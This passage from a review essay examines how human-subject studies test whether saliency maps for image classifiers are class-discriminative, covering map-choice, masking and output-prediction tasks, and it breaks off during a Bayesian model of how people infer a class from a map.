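A simpler approach is to make judges choose and then ask how confident they are. Alqaraawi and colleagues did this in their output-prediction task, using a four-point scale for confidence. A further question, such as whether the map marked both objects equally, could help explain the errors without affecting the main score.

### Similar classes or mosaics instead

A photograph of a single object can work if the classes are similar enough. In the map-choice task from Samuel and colleagues, each photograph showed one kind of animal, and the maps were for the model's four highest-scoring classes. This avoids overlap between objects, and the wrong options resemble mistakes that networks make. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* went further in its output-prediction task. For correctly classified images, the wrong option was the class that ResNet-50 most often confused with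 the right one.

The test still needs maps for both classes. If every map explains the animal's true class, a judge can ignore the map, name the animal, and always be right.

If all the maps highlight the same animal, judges have to tell classes apart by which body parts stand out. They can do this only if they know how the classes differ, and a layperson may not know whether the beak or the wing separates two species of gull. Müller found that, among studies in which laypeople classified similar birds or dogs, only the one by Kim and colleagues showed a benefit from saliency maps, and that study used generic labels, with random guessing as its baseline. If a network recognises both tigers and bobcats by the face, faithful maps for the two will look alike, so a judge's failure to tell them apart may be weak evidence against the method. The choice of animals also affects the score. Samuel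 and colleagues found that, across attribution methods, accuracy tended to be higher for giant pandas, gorillas and tigers than for humpback whales, polar bears and rhinoceroses.

Another option is to paste single-object photographs together into a mosaic. The tiles are the same size, the objects can't overlap, and the experimenter can combine any two classes and put them in either position. Automatic tests also use mosaics, so researchers could compare people's scores with computed ones on the same images.

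A mosaic that puts a photograph of a cat beside a photograph of a bus is unlike anything in most networks' training data, so the maps may not reflect how the network treats ordinary pictures. The task is also easy because a judge only needs to see which half of the map is brighter. A method could therefore score well on mosaics but fail on photographs where the objects overlap, such as a rider on a horse. Even when the tiles are the same size, one object may be more noticeable than the other, as with a face beside a chair.

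Ordinary photographs with two objects are best for the main test, because they are the kind of picture people would want explained. Mosaics would make a good warm-up or an easy comparison condition. Maps for similar classes on a single object make a useful harder test if the judges know the classes.

### Specification for a two-category test

1. Choose photographs with exactly two annotated categories, and have someone check them for unlabelled objects from the network's other classes. Record the size of each object and how much the two overlap.
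2. Record the network's score for both classes. If it has failed to detect one of the objects, report that photograph separately, since a poor map may then be the network's fault.
3. For every photograph and attribution method, make one map for each category with the same network and settings. Collect the same number of answers for both.
4. Assign maps to judges at random, and show each judge a given photograph only once. Someone who has just seen the "horse" map could otherwise work out the "person" map by comparison. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* took a similar precaution by giving each participant at most one cropped version of an image.
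5. Put the original photograph beside the map, and draw all maps in the same style. If they are masks, give them the same area and keep it no larger than the smaller object.
6. Ask "Which of these two classes does the highlighting explain?" Offer the two names in random order, with no "not sure" button and no hint of the target class or the model's prediction. Ask for confidence afterwards.
7. Begin with a few practice maps that have obvious answers, and decide in advance how many a judge must get right to continue. The same study of graphical perception used four such trials as an entry test.
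8. Mix in two kinds of control. For one, use a single picture as the map for both categories; accuracy should be close to 50%, and anything else points to a fault in the procedure. For the other, highlight the target object by hand, which shows how well people can do when the map is as clear as possible.
9. Report accuracy separately for the two categories, for the larger and smaller objects, and for photographs with and without overlap. Then give the overall average, with both categories of each photograph weighted equally.

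## Choosing the map that belongs to the right class

A judge who sees a single map can default to a favourite answer, which is why the two-category test needs so much balancing. The map-choice task mostly avoids this problem by asking the judge to pick the true class's map from a set of four. If a method produces the same map for all four classes and the maps are shown in random order, the expected score is 25%, even if the judge prefers faces or large objects.

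The drawback is that a judge can pick the right map without connecting it to a particular class. The right map may be the brightest of the four, or the one that fits the animal best, and a judge can pick it for that reason without knowing which classes the other three maps are for. This probably helps explain why Grad-CAM's scores in this task range from 26% to 71%.

### Nine methods on photographs of animals

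Samuel and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 20 animal classes from the Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2) dataset, and the network reached 96.6% accuracy. Each survey had 24 questions and drew about 20 to 25 responses. Participants knew something about machine learning but had no experience with explainable AI.

The surveys covered nine attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and plain gradients. Contrastive Excitation Backprop sends shares of the score, rather than gradients, back through the network, counting the target class as positive and all other classes as negative. FullGrad also uses the gradients for the biases, which are constants that each convolutional layer adds to its output. Integrated Gradients satisfies a set of axioms, including one that requires the pixels' shares to account for the whole output. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the network's output for the photograph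 and its output for a reference input. GradientSHAP uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Samuel and colleagues applied it to plain gradients and to Integrated Gradients.

The table also gives the average ratings, out of five, from their experiments on justifying mistakes and on consistency.

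| Method | What the map shows | Right map chosen | Justifies mistakes | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | regions | 43.9% | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | regions | 35.8% | 3.15 | 3.92 |
| Plain gradients | pixels | 31.7% | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| GradientSHAP | pixels | 23.7–31.7% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| SmoothGrad | pixels | 23.7–31.7% | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | pixels | 23.7–31.7% | 3.19 | 3.71 |
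| DeepLIFT | pixels | 23.7–31.7% | 3.13 | 3.36 |
| FullGrad | regions with fine detail | 23.7% | 3.36 | 4.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | pixels | 22.2% | 3.11 | 3.82 |

The four methods with a range scored somewhere between FullGrad and plain gradients.

Samuel and colleagues don't say how many answers each method received, so it's unclear how many of these scores differ from chance. But they chart every method's accuracy on each of the 20 animals, so each method would have had at least 20 questions and 400 answers. That implies a standard error of about two percentage points. On that basis, FullGrad and Integrated Gradients are indistinguishable from guessing, and plain gradients are about three standard errors above it.

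That probably overstates the evidence for plain gradients. Twenty people's answers to the same question aren't independent, because they may all choose a map that happens to look right. In the extreme case, where everyone gives the same answer to each question, the standard error would be nearly ten points. Plain gradients' lead over chance would then be meaningless, while Grad-CAM's lead of 18.9 points would still be about two standard errors. So I trust the Grad-CAM result, but not the exact order of the methods below it.

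### A map for an animal that isn't there

Each photograph showed one kind of animal, so the three wrong maps were usually for animals that weren't in the picture. A "bobcat" map for a photograph of a tiger still marks whatever raised the "bobcat" score, which might be the whiskers or the undergrowth. But the judge can't reject it for highlighting the bobcat instead of the tiger, as they could if the photograph showed both animals.

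The judge has to guess what the map for the true class should look like. Samuel and colleagues expected that an ideal map would separate the animal from the background or highlight obviously distinctive parts. A judge can therefore do well by picking the map that covers the animal best. This strategy would fail for a photograph of a cat and a dog, because a good "cat" map and a good "dog" map each cover an animal. Grad-CAM's 43.9% therefore can't be used to predict how well people would do when both classes are in the picture.

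Samuel and colleagues think that Grad-CAM and Contrastive Excitation Backprop did best partly because both mark large regions, and that fine detail may have hurt the other methods. They also give some credit to Contrastive Excitation Backprop's contrast between classes. The explanation based on region size is plausible, since a blob over a tiger is easier to judge than scattered pixels. But it can't fully explain the ranking, because plain gradients produce some of the finest detail and still came third, well ahead of FullGrad, which marks regions as well as details.

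Networks often recognise a class by parts, textures, colours or backgrounds. If a network identified a tiger by its stripes, a faithful map might mark a patch of flank, and a judge looking for the outline of a whole tiger might not choose it. Some wrong answers may therefore come from judges expecting the network to recognise animals as they do.

People chose FullGrad's map for the right class no more often than they would have by guessing, but they rated its consistency 4.51 out of 5 on average. About 61% of the responses for FullGrad in the consistency experiment were "strongly agree". Both results would make sense if FullGrad tends to outline the animal whatever the target class. Its maps would then look consistent across five photographs of the same bird, but they wouldn't help people tell four classes apart on one photograph.

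The consistency experiment can't reveal this problem because it showed maps only for the class that the network had correctly predicted. It also used a different dataset, of 200 bird species, so FullGrad may have behaved differently there. Samuel and colleagues conclude that GradientSHAP and FullGrad performed best. That is a fair reading of the ratings, but Grad-CAM was clearly ahead in the map-choice task.

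### Four maps of one bird

We also can't tell from the AWA2 scores whether the judges were finding the true class or the class the network predicted. The network was 96.6% accurate, so unless Samuel and colleagues deliberately picked mistakes, the two were nearly always the same.

HIVE, a framework by Kim, Meister and colleagues for testing visual explanations on people, includes a map-choice task that they call the distinction task. They recruited 50 participants per study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to the supplementary material, they prepared ten sets of ten photographs and gave each set to five people. The network had classified five of the photographs in each set correctly and five incorrectly. Participants saw four maps for each photograph. For a correct prediction, the maps explained the network's four highest-scoring classes. For a wrong one, they explained the top three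 and the true class.

Kim and colleagues withheld the class names, so the judges had to choose between labels like "class 1" and "class 2" using only the maps.

Two of the methods in HIVE, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM is applied to a ResNet-50 network. BagNet is itself a network that uses small patches of the image to make a heatmap of the evidence for each class, then adds up the values in each heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. A BagNet map therefore shows how much each part of the image contributes to the class score, much like a CAM map, and its faithfulness isn't in doubt.

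Kim and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of 200 bird species and on ImageNet. For each photograph, they asked which class was correct and which class the model had predicted. The table gives the accuracy on each question, separately for photographs the model classified correctly and incorrectly. Chance is 25% throughout.

| Photographs and method | True class, network right | True class, network wrong | Predicted class, network right | Predicted class, network wrong |
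|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the network classified a bird correctly, people picked the true class's map 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 45.6% of the time with BagNet. Each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so the gap is too large to be chance. But the gap is not only due to the attribution methods, because the maps came from two different networks. The networks also made different mistakes, so the two groups of judges saw different mixes of easy and hard photographs.

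### The true class and the predicted class

When the network misclassified a bird (first row), people using Grad-CAM could often tell which class it had predicted, but not which class was correct. They found the predicted class in 53.6% of cases, more than twice the chance level, and the true class in 26.4%, which is no better than guessing.

Suppose the photograph shows a herring gull and the network classifies it as a California gull. The judge sees four heatmaps over the same photograph. If the method is faithful, the "California gull" map should show strong evidence, because the network chose that class. The "herring gull" map need not look convincing, because the network gave that class a lower score. To find the true class, the judge would have to notice something in the maps that the network had available but failed to use.

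So the 26.4% figure counts against using the maps to catch the network's errors, but not really against Grad-CAM as a picture of what the network did. Kim and colleagues cared about catching errors, and they conclude that none of the methods they tested is yet reliable enough to help people make decisions with AI. When the network is wrong, asking about the model's prediction is a fairer test of whether maps for different classes look different.

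Comparing these results with 25% may even slightly understate how informative the maps are. Kim and colleagues don't report how often a judge picked the same map for both questions. If everyone always did, 53.6% of the choices on the misclassified birds went to the predicted class and 26.4% to the true class, leaving 20% for the other two maps, an average of 10% each. People would then have chosen the true class's map more often than either of those two, although most chose the predicted class's map. This doesn't follow if people answered the two questions separately. A cross-tabulation of the two answers would show how often they matched.

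In another HIVE task, people saw one predicted class at a time, with its map, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues say people tend to believe a prediction when given an explanation for it, which they call confirmation bias. The gap was wider on ImageNet (70.8% and 55.2%), but people still believed more than half of the incorrect predictions. With three example photographs of the predicted class added, people believed more of the correct bird predictions (83.2%) but only slightly fewer of the incorrect ones (63.2%).

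That result makes sense if a map for a predicted class generally looks strong, whether or not the prediction is right. Müller suggests a similar explanation for why saliency maps failed to help people with the network's mistakes in this and two other publications. She thinks this was likely because maps for correct and incorrect predictions looked almost identical.

### Picking the brightest map

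People who weren't told the species found the right map seven times out of ten, but they could have done so by comparing brightness. Kim and colleagues used one scale for all four Grad-CAM maps of a photograph, rather than the usual separate scale for each, to preserve the differences in intensity between them.

In the cat-and-dog example, the "cat" map has a peak of 3.2 and the "dog" map a peak of 3.6. On a shared scale, these become 0.89 and 1, so the "dog" map is slightly brighter. A judge who always picks the brightest map would correctly say that the network predicted a dog, without needing to know what a dog looks like.

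This shortcut works only some of the time, because Grad-CAM discards the evidence against a class. If the two "cat" weights were 1.2 and −1.0 instead of 0.8 and −0.5, the "cat" score would fall from 1.8 to 1.2, but the peak of its map would rise to 4.8. The "cat" map would then be the brightest, even though the "dog" score would lead by more than before.

BagNet's maps keep the negative evidence, so they contain everything needed to work out the prediction. The judge only has to find the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. People found it for only 50.4% of the correctly classified birds and 30.0% of the misclassified ones. Kim and colleagues, who describe the task as straightforward, conclude that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look alike to people.

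I suspect that people are also bad at adding up colours. Suppose one map has four cells with the values 5, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 2, 2 and 2. The totals are 8 and 9, so BagNet predicts the class of the second map, but the first has the most striking red spot. Real heatmaps have many more cells, and the totals for the top classes may be close, especially when the network makes a mistake. These maps are faithful and differ from class to class, but people still can't read the difference.

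People didn't seem to notice this difficulty. After the bird task, those who had used BagNet rated their understanding of the method 4.0 on average, where 4 means "good". Those who had used Grad-CAM rated theirs 3.5, though they had done much better than the BagNet users at picking the true class when the network was right.

It would be easy to measure how much brightness contributed by rerunning the Grad-CAM study with a separate scale for each map. If accuracy on the correctly classified birds fell from 71% to, say, 45%, most of the original success would have come from the strength of the evidence rather than its position. Samuel and colleagues don't say how they scaled their maps. If they used separate scales, that could partly explain why their Grad-CAM score was so much lower, but they also used a different network, photographs and participants.

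### ImageNet, with and without the label

When the network was right, people were less accurate on ImageNet than on birds with both methods. Their accuracy with Grad-CAM was 51.2% on ImageNet and 71.2% on birds, and with BagNet it was 38.4% and 45.6%. This may be surprising, because ImageNet's classes include many different animals and objects, whereas two species of gull may differ only in the beak.

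A possible reason is that maps for the wrong class fall on the object more often in ImageNet images than in bird images. When ResNet-50 had classified the image correctly, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map for its second choice missed the bird about a quarter of the time, but missed the object in ImageNet images only 7% of the time. A judge who looks for the map that falls on the object would therefore have an easier task with birds. This is speculative, because Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the judges' choices and automatic measures of this kind.

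Another possible cause is that some photographs contain several objects. A person who isn't told which object the label refers to might choose a good map for the wrong one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the ImageNet studies with the same photographs and showed people each photograph's true label, but not which class each map explained.

| Method | True class, network right | True class, network wrong | Predicted class, network right | Predicted class, network wrong |
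|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, no label | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Grad-CAM, label shown | 49.2% | 27.2% | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| BagNet, no label | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| BagNet, label shown | 34.8% | 27.2% | 42.8% | 32.8% |

Six of the eight scores fell, one stayed the same and one rose slightly. This somewhat surprised Kim and colleagues. They suggest that the label may lead people to prefer maps that fit the named object closely, and that a close fit could be a poor guide to both questions. If the photograph is labelled "toilet seat" and all four maps mark the toilet seat, the label doesn't help people choose among them.

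The paper's heading for this result, that labels hurt performance, is too strong. The largest drop is four points, and its standard error is nearly six. The eight comparisons also aren't independent, because each person contributed to four of the scores. The experiment does show that the label gave no large benefit, so confusion about which object to look for is unlikely to be the main reason people did badly on ImageNet.

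Class names could still be useful in other tasks. Kim and colleagues didn't let people match a map to a class name, as a naming task would, so nobody could reason that a map over the rider must be for "person" and a map over the horse for "horse".

### What it means to beat chance

Müller objects that chance is a weak baseline. With generic labels, only the maps differ between the four options, so it is no surprise that people do better with them than by guessing. Kim and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used chance as the baseline because they had removed the class names, so a condition without maps would have contained no relevant information.

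Both points are right, but they apply to different questions. Chance is the correct baseline for testing whether a person can see any difference between the map for the true class and the others. Testing whether saliency maps help people classify images requires a comparison with how well people do without them, and by that standard the results look much worse.

ResNet-50 was right on 81.0% of the bird test photographs, so someone who ignored the maps and accepted its top prediction would be right that often. If the photographs in the study were typical, people using Grad-CAM would find the true class for 71.2% of the photographs the network got right and 26.4% of those it got wrong, or 62.7% overall. For BagNet, the same calculation gives about 42% with the maps and 74.2% for the network alone. This isn't a criticism of the judges, since HIVE withheld the network's prediction, but it shows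 that 71% is far from useful in practice.

Studies that compare maps with no maps have mixed results on whether maps help people predict a model's output. Among those Müller reviewed, two found that saliency maps didn't help, one found that they did harm, and several others found effects that depended on the circumstances. None found a consistent benefit. In one set of experiments, people learned from the maps to predict which of two similar kinds of leaf a network would choose, but the maps didn't help when the network chose between two similar fox species that it often confused. That fits the drop in HIVE between correct and incorrect predictions, although people in the leaf and fox experiments learned how a network behaved over many examples, while those in HIVE compared four maps of one photograph.

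Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE on other grounds: its small scale, its fine-grained rating scales, and its use of bird classes when there was no sign that participants knew how 200 kinds of bird differ. They mainly criticise the part of HIVE that tests prototype methods, which explain a prediction by matching parts of the photograph to parts of training images. The complaint about rating scales doesn't apply to the map-choice results, since participants in that task picked one map out of four.

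The objection about birds applies only partly here, because a judge who goes by brightness needs no knowledge of birds. But an expert who recognised the species in the photograph could look for the map that marks its wing bar or beak, and might do better than 26.4% on the network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that their set-up is far from real use, and they suggest bird experts as an example of more suitable judges. Cost is unlikely to prevent a larger study, since the Grad-CAM version of the map-choice task took about seven minutes per person and cost $70 in total.

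## Recognising the class from the highlighted region alone

The experimenter ranks the pixels of a photograph by their values in a saliency map, keeps the top few per cent, blacks out the rest, and asks a judge what the object is. Masking prevents the judge from choosing the brightest map, as they could when comparing four maps. Some studies also show the heatmap next to the masked photograph.

Correct answers show that people can recognise the region, but not necessarily that the map is class-discriminative, because most studies of this kind used only one target class per photograph.

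### A "wolf" map on a photograph of a husky

In a photograph of a single husky, a saliency map for "wolf" may well mark the husky's face, because the network probably uses similar features for the two animals. If a mask hides everything except the face, people can still recognise the dog. If the options are "husky", "bus", "teapot" and "violin", nearly everyone will answer "husky", which correctly names the animal but not the class the map explains.

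Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a more extreme example. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A mask made from the flute map would presumably show a dog too. Rudin objects to demonstrating attribution methods only on the correct class, because readers then can't see whether the maps for other classes look the same.

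Testing both classes on the same photograph separates the two questions. The share of judges who answer "husky" to the "husky" mask measures how recognisable the region is. How far that share falls when other judges see the "wolf" mask measures how much the answer depends on the target class:

$$D = P(\text{answer "husky"} \mid \text{"husky" mask}) - P(\text{answer "husky"} \mid \text{"wolf" mask})$$

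If 95% answer "husky" to both masks, the region is highly recognisable but $D$ is zero. Suppose instead that the "husky" mask keeps the eyes and facial markings, while the "wolf" mask keeps some grey fur and the snow behind it. If 95% answer "husky" to the first mask and 55% to the second, $D$ is 40 percentage points, and people can use the difference between the two maps.

Judges might answer "husky" less often when shown the "wolf" mask without seeing anything wolf-like, because the mask could show only snow and leave them guessing. Showing that the region suggests a wolf requires judges to answer "wolf" more often for the "wolf" mask than for the "husky" mask, so "wolf" has to be one of the options.

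Recognising the class is easier in photographs with two objects, since each class has its own object to mark. Bilgiç and colleagues used 50 such photographs in a study with 200 participants. They showed heatmaps and asked, "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" The options included two objects in the photograph, so the question resembles the one in the Grad-CAM experiment.

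### MorphoSHAP and three rivals

In the *MorphoSHAP* user study, each photograph had one right answer, the class of the object. The study tests a method that divides a photograph into nested shapes, based on differences in brightness, and estimates a Shapley value for each. It compares this method with Grad-CAM, PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT. The last two also assign Shapley-style values to regions, but PartitionSHAP cuts the image along horizontal and vertical lines, whereas ShapBPT adapts its regions to the image's content.

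The 150 photographs each came from a different ImageNet class. Each participant saw 20 of them, five per method, in random order. The screen showed a heatmap beside the masked photograph, and the options were four classes and "Not sure". For MorphoSHAP, the mask kept only the most important shape, and the masks for the other three methods had the same area.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
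| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

The paper reports 43 participants and 976 trials, but 43 people with 20 photographs each would give only 860 trials. The appendix also lists 42 participants instead of 43. If the 976 trials were split evenly, each method had 244. If the answers were also independent, Grad-CAM's lead over MorphoSHAP is less than one standard error, while its lead over PartitionSHAP is about three.

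*MorphoSHAP* reports a significant difference in accuracy among the four methods and concludes from it that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class. That conclusion is too strong, since Grad-CAM was slightly more accurate. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time weren't significant.

After each answer, participants saw the whole photograph with its label and chose the clearest heatmaps. They preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, although they had recognised objects at least as well from Grad-CAM's masks.

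The answer options probably made the task easier. Many ImageNet classes have obscure names, so each option included a broad category supplied by a language model, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". This is sensible, because the study wasn't meant to test knowledge of dog breeds. But if only one of the four options is a dog, a judge who can make out some fur and a muzzle will get it right, and the "wolf" mask of the husky would easily pass such a test.

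### Peek-a-boom with an attribution method

A fixed mask gives one score per method. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) instead measured how much of a photograph people need to see. They adapted Peek-a-boom, an online game in which one player, Boom, uncovers parts of a picture and the other, Peek, guesses what it shows. In their version, an attribution method replaces Boom.

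Workers first saw the top 5% of pixels and chose between the correct label, several random wrong labels and an "I don't know" button. If they answered wrongly or didn't know, they saw more of the photograph and tried again. About 3,200 workers took part, giving ten evaluations for each combination of photograph and method. The photographs covered 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal, and the maps came from a ResNet-50 network.

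The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels shown. If everyone could name every object from the first 5% of pixels, the score would be 0.975, counting accuracy as zero when nothing is visible.

| Method | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 |
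| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Guided Backpropagation came second on both sets, and on animals it was close to Grad-CAM. In the Grad-CAM experiment, people shown Guided Backpropagation maps named the right class less often than they would have by guessing. The difference makes sense if Guided Backpropagation picks out the edges of whatever is in the photograph. Lu and colleagues left out photographs with more than one kind of animal, so those edges usually helped people identify the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method would reveal parts of both animals, whichever was the target class. The difference between the two results is probably the clearest sign that a method can produce recognisable regions without being class-discriminative.

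Grad-CAM's lead may also be partly due to the shape of its regions. Lu and colleagues point out that its coarse grid produces mostly connected areas. A connected region covering five per cent of a photograph can show a whole face, but the same number of pixels scattered over a dog may look like speckle. Masks therefore put pixel methods at a disadvantage that has little to do with whether they found the right object.

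The random pixels score fairly well partly because workers could guess again. A wrong guess rules out one label, so the next guess is easier even if the newly revealed pixels are useless. This affects all the methods, so the scores are best read as differences from the bottom row.

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) describes an experiment in which people saw masked faces and named the emotional expression. All the options fit a face, so recognising the face wasn't enough, and the mask had to keep the parts that distinguish one expression from another. Of the three methods tested, plain gradients gave the lowest accuracy, and people were least uncertain with Guided Backpropagation. This is a harder test of the highlighted region than recognising an object, but it still doesn't show whether the region would change for another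 target class.

### Lighthouses, dining rooms and deserts

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues gave participants a single label instead of a list of options. Participants saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then saw 5% of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Half of the labels were wrong, so chance accuracy was 50%.

The 60 photographs showed lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. Müller and colleagues used two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, to select segments to explain a ResNet-152 network. XRAI divides a photograph into areas and ranks them by the Integrated Gradients values of their pixels. For comparison, the researchers also took two sets of segments from people, one based on where people looked while classifying the photographs and the other on areas they outlined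 by hand.

In the first experiment, with 24 participants, a wrong label could be any of the other five classes, so someone who saw a dark rectangle could reject "desert" without knowing it was a computer monitor. Overall, people made errors on 9.5% of Grad-CAM segments and 13.2% of XRAI segments, compared with 6.0% for gaze and 7.1% for drawings.

The second experiment, with 24 new participants, made guessing by elimination harder. A wrong label now always came from the most similar class, so a desert appeared with "wheat field" and a lighthouse with "windmill". The table gives the error rates and mean response times.

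| Segments | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0%, 900 ms | 6.2%, 1,026 ms | 12.9%, 1,014 ms |
| Drawings | 4.2%, 828 ms | 9.0%, 995 ms | 10.4%, 947 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%, 1,059 ms | 6.0%, 976 ms | 15.0%, 1,002 ms |
| XRAI | 7.5%, 947 ms | 16.2%, 1,292 ms | 19.4%, 1,088 ms |

Neither attribution method was better for every type of image. People made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on photographs of single objects (lighthouses and windmills), but far fewer on indoor scenes. The difference on landscapes wasn't significant. Müller and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more telling top. Indoors, it tended to highlight the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI highlighted chair seats, table legs and windows, which could belong to either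 room.

The second experiment comes closer to the husky problem because the wrong label is a plausible alternative. But on the trials with a wrong label, only the word changed, and the segment still came from a map explaining the network's decision about the photograph. To test whether the maps were class-discriminative, researchers would have to compute a "windmill" map for the lighthouse photograph and see whether people then accepted "windmill" more often.

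### Fragments for right and wrong labels

*Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019), a small pilot study, included regions chosen for wrong labels. The researchers photographed seven everyday objects and made two "anchors" for each. An anchor is the photograph cut down to the regions that supported a label. For one anchor, a volunteer labelled the photograph and marked the important regions. For the other, the Inception v3 network supplied the label and LIME chose the regions. LIME divides an image into patches and fits a simple model to estimate which patches supported the network's decision.

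Twenty researchers from several disciplines each saw one anchor per object on paper and tried to identify the object. Fifteen returned their questionnaires. They named the object correctly for 75.64% of the anchors made for a correct label and 18.52% of those made for a wrong one. They also found the anchors for wrong labels much harder, rating their difficulty 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.66 for correct labels.

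Fifteen people with seven anchors each would give 105 answers, and the percentages would then correspond to 59 correct out of 78 and 5 out of 27. Since each person saw a random half of the anchors, probably only three or four of the 14 had a wrong label.

The large drop suggests that a region chosen for the wrong label often leaves out what makes the object recognisable, which would be some evidence that the regions depend on the label. However, the study mostly compares different objects, and an object that is easy to mislabel may be hard to recognise anyway. For example, one person mistook a bottle opener for a key with the whole photograph in view, so others could easily fail to name such an object from a fragment.

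The published score also counts only the object's correct label, even when the fragment explains a wrong one. If a fragment of the bottle opener explains the label "key" and a participant answers "key", they have read the explanation correctly but are marked wrong. In such cases, the share of people who named the label that the fragment was meant to explain would be more informative. Schuessler and Weiß acknowledge that anchors explain only why a label was chosen, and they planned to study whether anchors can also help people see why another label wasn't.

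### When people and networks need different pixels

A recognisable region can also be of little use to the network. Müller and colleagues gave the same 5% segments to the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining. For offices and dining rooms, the correct class was never among its top five, whichever way the segment had been chosen. People's error rate on the Grad-CAM segments of these rooms was only 6.0%. Their task was easier, because they accepted or rejected one label while the network chose from 365 classes, and they could also use what they know about dishes and dining tables.

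Networks can classify images from pixels that are too few for people to recognise the class reliably. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took small photographs in ten classes and removed the pixels that networks needed least. With only 5% of the pixels left, the networks were 92% to 95% accurate, about the same as on whole photographs. Four people classified 100 of these images and got 19.2% right on average, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

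For such a network, a faithful map can look like nonsense, and a method that instead showed a neat picture of the object would score much higher in a recognition test.

### Why the task is still worth using

The best argument for masks is that people recognise an ordinary scene almost at once when they see the whole photograph, so a map adds little. Müller and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people classified fully visible images no better with maps than without them, regardless of the maps' quality. A mask forces people to rely on what the method selected. Müller and colleagues describe their experiments as basic research into which image content is useful to people, and they don't claim that anyone should use a classifier this way.

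Masks were useful for showing that XRAI's indoor regions were uninformative and that Grad-CAM missed the tops of lighthouses. A preference vote might not have explained these differences. Masks also suit explanations that are meant to work as small excerpts. If a system shows a user only a fragment of each photograph, it matters a great deal whether the user can tell what the fragment is.

The results would be easier to interpret with a better control than random pixels, which almost any connected region will beat. A suitable control would be a map of what stands out to the eye, made without using the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes such a map in experiments where people learned to predict a model's answers. If people recognised the husky just as well from a mask based on that map, we could conclude little about the network from their success with the "husky" mask.

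## How people infer a class from a map

Someone who recognises a husky from its face alone must already have some idea of what a "husky" map should show. Yang, Folke and Shafto build on such expectations in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposing that people first assume a classifier would give the same answer they would. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible class, and shift their guess towards the class whose map it most resembles.

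### The map a person would have drawn

The theory describes an output-prediction task. A judge sees a photograph $x$ and a saliency map $e$, and says which class $c$ the model chose. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\, P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge would answer $c$ without a map. The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ measures how likely the judge would be to give map $e$ as their own explanation for calling the photograph a $c$. The sum runs over all the available classes.

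The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to $e^P$, the map that people would draw for that class:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \text{sim}[e(c,x),\, e^P(c,x)]\right)\right]$$

The positive number $\lambda$, the theory's only free parameter, sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps diverge. The exponential form comes from Shepard's law of generalisation in psychology. According to this law, the less alike two things are, the less readily people extend what they know about one to the other.

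For similarity, Yang, Folke and Shafto use the cosine, where $i$ runs over the pixels:

$$\text{sim}[e, e^P] = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}}$$

Every map is scaled so that its lowest pixel is 0 and its highest is 1. The similarity between two maps is 0 if they highlight entirely different pixels and 1 if they have the same pattern. The map is written as $e(c,x)$ in the formula, but the judge sees only one map and compares it with a different imagined map for each class.

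If there are only two options, $A$ and $B$, the factor $\lambda$ in front of the exponential cancels out. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the map's similarity to the two imagined maps, the odds become

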